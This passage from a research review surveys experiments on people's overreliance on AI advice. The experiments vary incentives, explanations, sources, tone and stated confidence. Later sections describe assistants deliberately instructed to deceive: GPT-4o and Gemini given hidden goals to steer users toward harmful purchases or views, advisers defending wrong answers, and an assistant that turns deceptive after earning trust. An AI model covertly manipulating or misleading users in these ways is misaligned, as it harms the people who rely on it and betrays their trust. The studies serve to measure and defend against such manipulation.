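Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payments alone. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to be in a language model's training data, and Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, almost always got them wrong.

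In Study 1a, people could ask the model the questions, which cut the share of "don't know" answers from 36% to 6%. About a tenth of the requests failed for technical reasons, so in Study 1b the researchers showed people wrong answers that the model had given earlier. "Don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%.

The later experiments added payments for some participants, who gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question, and in Study 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

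| | "Don't know", no AI → AI | Right answers, no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The payments helped only partly. In Study 3, they reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and among people with AI, they raised the share of right answers in all three experiments. But paid participants with AI still got far fewer questions right than people without it. Under these rules, participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. Based on the Study 3 figures, a typical paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared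 with 3 cents for one without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question.

People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it. With payments, it rose from 37.7 to 73.5. If people believe their answers are probably right, a penalty for wrong ones gives them little reason to hold back.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so people who use such models had some reason to expect a right answer. By Fok and Weld's standard, which asks what a user had reason to believe, many of these participants acted reasonably in relying on a bad assistant. Relying on it still harmed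 them. Without payments, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments, so many people gave up answers they would have got right alone.

In another payment experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people use an AI fact-checker to help them check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve their judgments or reduce overreliance.

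### When higher stakes increase deference

In one experiment, raising the stakes seems to have made overreliance worse. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a bone disease in X-rays of invented creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. The low-stakes group was diagnosing a mild disease, for a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and would lose a £4.50 bonus if accuracy fell below 90%.

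The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with AI and followed more of its wrong diagnoses, a small to medium effect (r = 0.27). When people had first been right and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes (p = 0.054). People who took longer were more likely to stick with a right answer in the low-stakes group, but not in the high-stakes group.

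The bonus rules cannot explain this result. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 70% right, enough for part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one, so the high-stakes group had more reason to look for the AI's errors. The result also goes against the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, in which the effort of thinking matters less to people as the stakes rise, so they should defer less.

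Johnson suggests that the images were hard enough to make people unsure of their own judgment, and that under pressure they preferred to share responsibility with the AI. But the experiment was small. Participants in both groups also typically gave the diagnosis the highest possible importance rating, so the story about a deadly disease may have made little difference. The bonus depended on overall accuracy, so it was hard to see how much any single mistake would reduce it.

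### When a reward helps

A reward for accuracy can make people try harder, but extra effort helps only if they are able to find the error. In the formula, a larger L makes checking more worthwhile only in proportion to d, the chance that a check succeeds. A person who works through a bat-and-ball question again can see that 10 cents is wrong. People could solve the hard mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues with patience, and a larger bonus reduced overreliance there too. But thinking harder doesn't help people identify the color of a uniform they don't remember, and the X-rays called for a judgment that people could not easily verify.

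When effort doesn't help, people have to choose whether to believe the AI or themselves, and a larger reward could push them either way. It made the film participants somewhat warier of the AI and may have made Johnson's participants warier of themselves. Feedback can help in such cases because it shows people how often the AI is wrong, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. The fact-checking result fits this account less well, since people could look up the sentences online.

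Whether people choose to consult the advice seems to matter less here than it does for deadlines. People answered "don't know" about as rarely when Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically as when they had to request it. However, participants who had to request the advice did so on most questions, so displaying it automatically changed little.

Another drawback of paying for right answers is that a copied answer earns as much as one that took work. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein and colleagues describe this problem and propose an extra bonus for right answers that people reach without accepting the AI's answer. To cancel the advantage of copying, the bonus has to equal the amount a person would pay to avoid the effort, divided by their chance of being right. A worker who would pay 2 euros to avoid the effort and would be right 85% of the time needs a bonus of about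 2.35 euros.

In one experiment, 180 people identified objects in distorted photographs and could see how confident the AI was about each one. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they reached the right answer independently. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for an independent right answer, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group. The third group's targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, whereas the second group's flat bonus led people to pursue the extra payment even when this made their decisions worse. An employer copying the targeted scheme would need an AI whose low confidence reliably marks the cases where people do better alone.

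## Experiments on how advice is explained and worded

Whether people catch a mistake also depends on what the AI shows them along with its answer. Chatbots usually give reasons, and many include links, use a friendly tone or express confidence.

An explanation can expose an error, for example by including a figure that contradicts the answer. It can also make the answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. In the formula e × d × L > c, an explanation that exposes errors makes checking easier (lower c) or more likely to succeed (higher d). One that persuades lowers the user's estimate of e, the chance that the advice is wrong.

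To tell whether an explanation helps people spot errors or only persuades them to follow the advice, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice. If the explanation helps people spot errors, they follow wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before. If it only persuades them, they follow both more often.

Accuracy alone cannot separate the two. On yes-or-no questions, an explanation changes accuracy by

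p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the increase in following right advice and b is the increase in following wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a persuasive explanation leads people to follow 10 percentage points more of all its advice. Accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although people have become no better at spotting mistakes.

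### Written reasoning and highlighting

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of explaining AI advice, written reasoning and highlighting. The 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They were taught that good praise is specific and credits effort rather than ability. Each person judged 20 examples in each of five formats: without AI, with only a verdict from GPT-4, and with that verdict plus written reasoning, highlighting or both. The highlighting marked the words that met the standard for good praise. GPT-4's verdict was wrong on four of every 20 examples.

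| Format | Wrong verdicts followed | Right verdicts rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | (53%) | (24%) | 71% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 78% | 12% | 75% |

These figures are averages of the results for tutors and other participants. The percentages in brackets show how often people made the same mistakes without AI. On examples that GPT-4 got wrong, the verdict alone therefore raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points, and the written reasoning raised it by another six or seven.

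Written reasoning made people follow more of GPT-4's wrong verdicts and reject fewer of its right ones (p = .004 for both), as would be expected if the reasoning persuaded people whether or not the verdict was right. Highlighting had no clear effect on either. The differences in accuracy between explanation formats could be due to chance, and with every format people scored below the 80% they would have reached by always following GPT-4.

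People probably read the reasoning and found it convincing. They spent about six or seven seconds on an example when they saw only the verdict and 10 to 12 when they also saw the reasoning, so haste does not explain the result. Highlighting may have failed to expose errors because three of every four errors were cases where GPT-4 had rejected good praise, which presumably contained little to highlight.

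The trained tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the other participants when they saw only the verdict (66% against 76%), but they also rejected more correct ones (21% against 13%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to expertise. However, the tutors were no more accurate than the others without AI, so they may instead have been more confident or more sceptical.

### Showing how an AI reached its verdict

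Another way to explain a verdict is to show the separate judgments behind it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people decided whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its technical specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the two separate verdicts differed.

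Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI's advice both when it was right (from 69.8% to 74.7%) and when it was wrong (from 58.1% to 64.2%). They did not get better at telling when the AI was right. The increase occurred only for cars on which the verdicts agreed. Disagreement between the verdicts did not change people's decisions.

The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments may well be a sign of accuracy. Designers might hope to use disagreement as a warning, so participants' lack of response to it is more discouraging. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

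Half of the participants also received written explanations. These raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People also followed wrong advice slightly more often, but that rise could be due to chance. Accuracy improved by about three percentage points, but there was no reliable evidence that the explanations had a different effect on right advice than on wrong advice. The most accurate group, which saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% that someone would have scored by always following the AI.

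### Sources and evidence

Sources let users check an answer against something the AI did not write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of sources in a study of 308 people. They wrote yes-or-no and either-or questions based on children's trivia books and kept the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer. Each participant in the study answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

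| Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people followed more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guess wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers, by 10 points, and more likely to follow right ones, by six, so they helped people tell wrong answers from right ones.

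The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right half of the time, and at that rate sources without an explanation led to the most right answers. If the AI were right more than about 57% of the time and people followed its answers at the same rates, sources plus an explanation would do better. The extra right answers people followed would then outnumber the extra wrong ones. Sources alone could still be safer where a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good.

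People opened a link on about a quarter of the questions that included links. If only those who clicked changed their minds, about one in three of them must have rejected a wrong answer they would otherwise have followed. That is plausible, since forty-five participants wrote that they did not follow Theta's answer when the links contradicted it, and sources raised the average time spent on wrong answers from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

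Links can also make an answer more persuasive. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Kim and colleagues had checked that the links were real and relevant, and found the pages mostly accurate. But chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the answer, and those links could make an answer seem credible without helping anyone find the mistake.

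Web access did not reliably help people in an experiment with harder questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions on which many online sources were misleading or only partly relevant. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate, although those who consulted more AI tools were. Participants decided how much to check, so these results are only correlations, but they fit the idea that a source helps when it clearly shows the error.

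People check more when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The researchers also designed the task to make people evaluate the AI, which may partly explain why they read more than Kim and colleagues' participants.

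One group saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score. A second also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons why the score was higher or lower. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
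| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance. People who saw written reasons opened fewer documents, apparently without making many more mistakes. Warren and colleagues may be right that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence, but every group had access to it, so the experiment cannot show what effect the explanations would have had without it. Participants also lost nothing by doing more research, which made it easier to decline a verdict than it often is in practice.

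### Stated confidence and visible contradictions

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". All four figures are multiples of four, which suggests that each may rest on only about 25 judgments, but the gap between the lowest and highest is too wide for a small sample to explain.

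Such wording reduces harm only if the AI sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Warren and colleagues balanced their materials so that the certainty score was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. People still used 62.6% of the verdicts with a score above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower score. An AI whose stated confidence does not match its accuracy could therefore mislead people by sounding sure of its mistakes and make them reject good advice by sounding doubtful.

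Hedging can still help. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on an AI's answers to medical questions. Yazan and colleagues point out that participants with the AI were nevertheless less accurate than those without it.

Longer explanations of uncertainty have been less successful. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one verdict on a claim about wind turbines was "False" with 31% certainty, followed by a list of passages that had raised or lowered the certainty. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

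However, a contradiction within an explanation can be a useful warning. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT also treated contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

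This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and something else about those questions could have made people doubt the answers. People also get this warning only when the AI visibly contradicts itself. A better model might do that less often, so more of its remaining errors would come with a coherent explanation.

### Warmth and conversational style

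Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone makes people follow more advice. Half of their participants used a chatbot with a neutral style. The others saw the same answers rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emotional words and emojis, and end with an offer to explore the topic further.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = .030). It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by almost as much, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but because the two effects are so similar in size, warmth seems to have made the chatbot more persuasive in general.

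The extra agreement did not reliably lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's answer probably chose another wrong one. The two styles also differed only modestly, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66. The warm style had no clear effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit, as 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none.

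In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied conversational style using false health claims. They told 477 American adults that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. McVerry reports that the assistant claimed, among other things, that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). The conversation followed a script, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Век (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026). In the more conversational version, the assistant greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter.

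People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the assistant seeming less mechanical and more capable of human judgment. According to Век, the conversational style did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the claims. Some could not check, some saw only a cue about verification, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to click it. The cue alone made little difference, but people who checked found the information less credible. Of the 122 people who had the choice, 61 checked.

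The experiment measured belief rather than action, and someone might find the assistant credible without replacing chemotherapy with ginger. Because all the tested claims were false, the experiment also cannot show whether checking makes people better at judging advice or just more suspicious of it. If people who checked a true claim also lost some trust in it, the button would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

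### Medical answers that sound right

People find it hard to judge medical answers even without a friendly tone. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online health platform and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate ones. In the main experiment, 96 people each imagined being the patient and read ten questions with answers from either the doctors or GPT-3, without knowing who had written them.

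| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, more accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI's, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People were about as willing to follow the less accurate AI answers as the doctors' answers, and only slightly less willing than they were to follow the more accurate AI answers. These differences could be due to chance. Length does not explain the similarity, because the three sets of answers had similar word counts. Clarity may have helped the AI's answers, since participants found them easier to understand than the doctors'.

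The study probably overstates the danger. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. Six other physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, scored the AI's about as highly as the doctors'. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been no worse than a doctor's. The participants also had no illness to worry about and did not have to act on the advice.

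An AI can influence people's views on health without giving reasons. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), people rated whether health statements were true, and more than half moved their rating toward the AI's answer after learning only whether it considered the statement true or false. Getting a suggestion at all often mattered more than what kind it was. Removing the explanation from bad advice may therefore make it a little less convincing, but many people will still follow it.

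### One wrong answer in three styles

Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together at full dose. The chatbot says yes, but both medicines contain paracetamol, and the combined amount would exceed the safe daily limit.

Most people will probably follow a chatbot's wrong answer if it comes without an explanation or sources. Kim and colleagues' participants followed about 78% of such answers.

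The chatbot might instead add that the medicines treat different symptoms, one congestion and the other pain. This explanation is fluent and true, but it leaves out that both contain the same ingredient. Judging by Kim and colleagues' figures, about 83 people in 100 would follow the advice. A warm tone would probably raise that number.

If the chatbot links to the leaflets for both medicines, a user who opens them can see that each contains paracetamol. The corresponding figure is still high, at about 68 in 100, because most people don't open links. Showing the relevant lines of the leaflets beside the answer would probably help more, because Warren and colleagues' participants often read evidence that was on the same page.

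The numbers come from trivia questions, and people might be more careful with advice about medicines. The order of the three styles is more likely to hold there than the size of the gaps between them, especially the small gap between the bare answer and the fluent one.

Written reasoning could also expose the mistake. If the chatbot listed the ingredients and doses of each medicine, the user could see paracetamol twice without opening anything. An explanation helps when it makes the error easier to find, as the highlighted routes did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. To do that, it has to include the fact that conflicts with the advice, in a form the user can recognise. Someone who doesn't know that paracetamol is dangerous in large doses could read the whole list and still take both medicines.

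## Experiments with assistants instructed to mislead

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask follow-up questions or object. In most of the experiments described so far, this would have made little difference because the researchers had fixed the wrong advice beforehand. An assistant instructed to mislead, however, argues for the bad option and responds to objections. Questioning it takes little effort, so c is low in the formula e × d × L > c. But if the assistant can defend a wrong answer convincingly, d is low too, and the user may become more confident in the mistake.

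### Five conversations with one adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments with 1,057 people. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

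In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against whatever answer the participant had given. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it would defend an assigned answer. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

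| | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, person unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, person unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, person sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, person sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
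| Experiment 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and learned to discount the adviser that was always wrong. It still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation. That conversation covered the question each person had been least confident about, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The gap is notable because participants had just seen the adviser give four wrong answers and rated their willingness to follow it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

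In Experiment 2, where people got no feedback, those whose adviser had always been wrong were following it by the fifth conversation as readily as those whose adviser had always been right. They had caught some of its errors. In the earlier conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, they switched 53% of the time, compared with 83% for people whose adviser was always right. But they don't seem to have concluded that the adviser itself was unreliable.

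These first two experiments show persuasion more clearly than harm. Because the adviser always disagreed in the fifth conversation, it was right about half the time and corrected roughly as many people as it misled. In Experiment 1, accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Experiment 3 comes closer to measuring harm. The fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was from a right answer to a wrong one. Without feedback, 48% of people switched if the adviser had always been wrong before, and 38% if it had always been right. That difference could be due to chance (p = .351), so it isn't evidence that bad advisers are more persuasive than good ones.

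With feedback, only 21% of people gave up their right answer when the adviser had always been wrong before, while 67% did when it had always been right. Feedback seems to have protected people from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable when a good one misled them for the first time. Shaw and Nave's participants got a reward along with their feedback, but people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing for a right answer, which may have made them more willing to give in.

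Knowing the subject helped people resist the AI only when they were sure of what they knew. In a model fitted to data from all four experiments, the AI talked people with 50% confidence out of right and wrong answers about equally often. At 90% confidence, it talked them out of about 60% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones. But confidence was a poor guide to who needed correcting, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

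### One-line hints and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a hint naming an answer, with no conversation. In the fifth round, 17% of them switched to that answer, compared with 42% of those who talked to the AI. When participants got feedback, the hints' track record also mattered. They followed 25% of wrong hints if the earlier ones had all been right and 6% if the earlier ones had all been wrong. People can evidently learn from feedback whether to trust a source without having a conversation, but an AI that argues for its answer influences them much more from the start.

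In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both were told to defend an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the first conversation where people disagreed with their adviser, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the human 50%. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as an AI, so its success did not depend on passing for a person.

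Human advisers were much less successful when they defended a wrong answer (33%) than a right one (65%). The gap was smaller for the AI (63% and 78%). However, the human advisers were not experts, and a physics teacher might have done better than both them and the AI. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

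### Telling a mistake from a hidden aim

After Experiment 1, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser's wrong statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 for the adviser that was always wrong, and 4.3 and 4.2 for the one that was always right in the first four conversations. Participants thought both explanations were more likely when the adviser had made more errors, but they did not favour the true one, that it had been instructed to mislead.

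If an assistant makes honest mistakes about medicines, the user has a reason to check its answers about them. If it is trying to sell a medicine, the user should also discount its arguments, its choice of evidence and its replies to objections.

People may recognise manipulation and still give in to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of warning tools, therefore separately measures how often people flag a manipulative message and how often they choose the option the AI favours.

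### Purchases and personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices that depend more on judgment and less on knowledge than quiz questions do. They gave 233 people either three purchases to consider, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a fictional person's needs and offered four options, one best and three harmful. The harmful options included buying something over the person's budget and avoiding an emotional problem.

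Participants rated the options, talked with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

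| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures for purchases are slightly different in the paper's abstract, at 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional scenarios, harmful shifts were about 29 percentage points more common with the hidden goal. The researchers also counted moves from one harmful option to another, so not every shift meant that someone had abandoned a good choice.

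Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not increase these shifts, so a company or criminal would need little expertise to produce them. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people did not notice the manipulation, and between 76% and 87% described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

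All the choices were hypothetical, and people may be easier to sway when choosing for a fictional person than when spending their own money. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses for their protection, and some of them might have been easier to mislead than those who took part.

### Manipulative language and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures an AI's use of manipulative language separately from its success in changing people's minds, since either can occur without the other. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define propensity as the share of an AI's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, and efficacy as how often people change their beliefs or act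 after the conversation.

Participants stated a view on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictional health supplements. Two groups then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to covertly move them towards a particular view or choice. It was also told to use manipulative cues with one group, and not to deceive or make up facts with the other. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

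The researchers measured how often manipulative cues appeared only in the policy conversations. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The AI judge that counted them was about 95% accurate on clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set with many borderline cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The next table covers people who initially disagreed with the side that the AI or the cards promoted. It shows how many changed sides, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' reported results.

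| | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided cards | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| AI with a covert goal | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| AI with a covert goal and instructions to manipulate | 65% | 49% | 55% |

Assistants instructed to manipulate people on public policy used manipulative cues more than three times as often, but did not clearly change more minds. Some kinds of cue were associated with less persuasion. A developer who tests only how often a model uses manipulative language could therefore miss a model that steers people effectively without it.

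The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only when it was told to manipulate. The cards worked unusually well there, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics. The weak result in health may therefore be due more to this model and these cards than to people's resistance to bad health advice.

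Results for India differed from those for the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the United Kingdom and the United States showed no clear difference. For example, Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held. These comparisons pool people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether one population is easier for an AI to manipulate.

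None of the options was clearly bad, either. A risky fund suits some investors, and people can reasonably support or oppose a policy. The studies measure how far an AI with a hidden goal can sway people, and whether that harms them depends on the goal.

### An assistant that became deceptive

Users of a real assistant have often had good experiences with it before it misleads them. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on a small scale in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. Over three rounds, they asked 917 people nine questions about news and history videos of up to about four minutes. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had processed them. For some of the participants with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

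The deceptive assistant reduced accuracy most among people who had not watched the part of the video that contained the answer. Their accuracy in the deceptive round fell to around 20%, which was 29 percentage points below the group without AI for short videos and 32 points below it for longer ones. Among people who had watched that part, accuracy was 9 points lower for short videos and 5 points lower for longer ones. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

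People chose what to watch, so those who watched may also have been more careful in other ways. But the comparison leaves out part of the harm, because people watched less when they had the assistant. Without AI, they answered 75% of the questions after watching the relevant part of the video. With AI, they watched the relevant part without consulting the assistant on only 26% of questions, and on 42% they asked the assistant and opened no video. When the assistant became deceptive, the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer ones, still a small minority.

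Møller and colleagues caution that their result reflects trust built up in the first two rounds as well as the deception. They had no group whose assistant was deceptive from the start, so they could not measure how much the earlier trust contributed. Its effect may be modest. In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, people already gave way to the AI in 83% of first disagreements. After the AI gave four right answers in a row, this rose only to 90%, a change that could be due to chance.

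### Accidental errors and commercial motives

Most bad advice in ordinary use is unintended, and it reaches people under different conditions from those in the experiments, including how often the assistant is wrong. If an assistant errs 5% of the time, a person who consults it four times has only a 19% chance of getting any wrong answers. Some participants in the conversation experiments got four in a row and saw each one corrected on the screen. Ordinary users seldom get such clear evidence that an assistant is unreliable. The finding that people need feedback to recognise a bad adviser probably applies to accidental errors too, because it doesn't depend on why the adviser is wrong, and people also learned from feedback about bare hints.

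The high rates of persuasion are less likely when an assistant has made an honest mistake, because it has no instruction to defend the mistake and may correct itself when the user objects. Even with instructions to persist, the AI advisers in those experiments abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations. When an adviser abandoned its position, 8% of the people who had disagreed with it adopted its assigned answer, compared with 71% when the adviser kept it.

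Ordinary assistants also tend to agree with their users, and an experiment whose adviser always disagrees cannot measure that risk. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, which had no instruction to steer them, some talked to another participant, and some got no advice. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but the differences in average donations could be due to chance (£25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 without advice).

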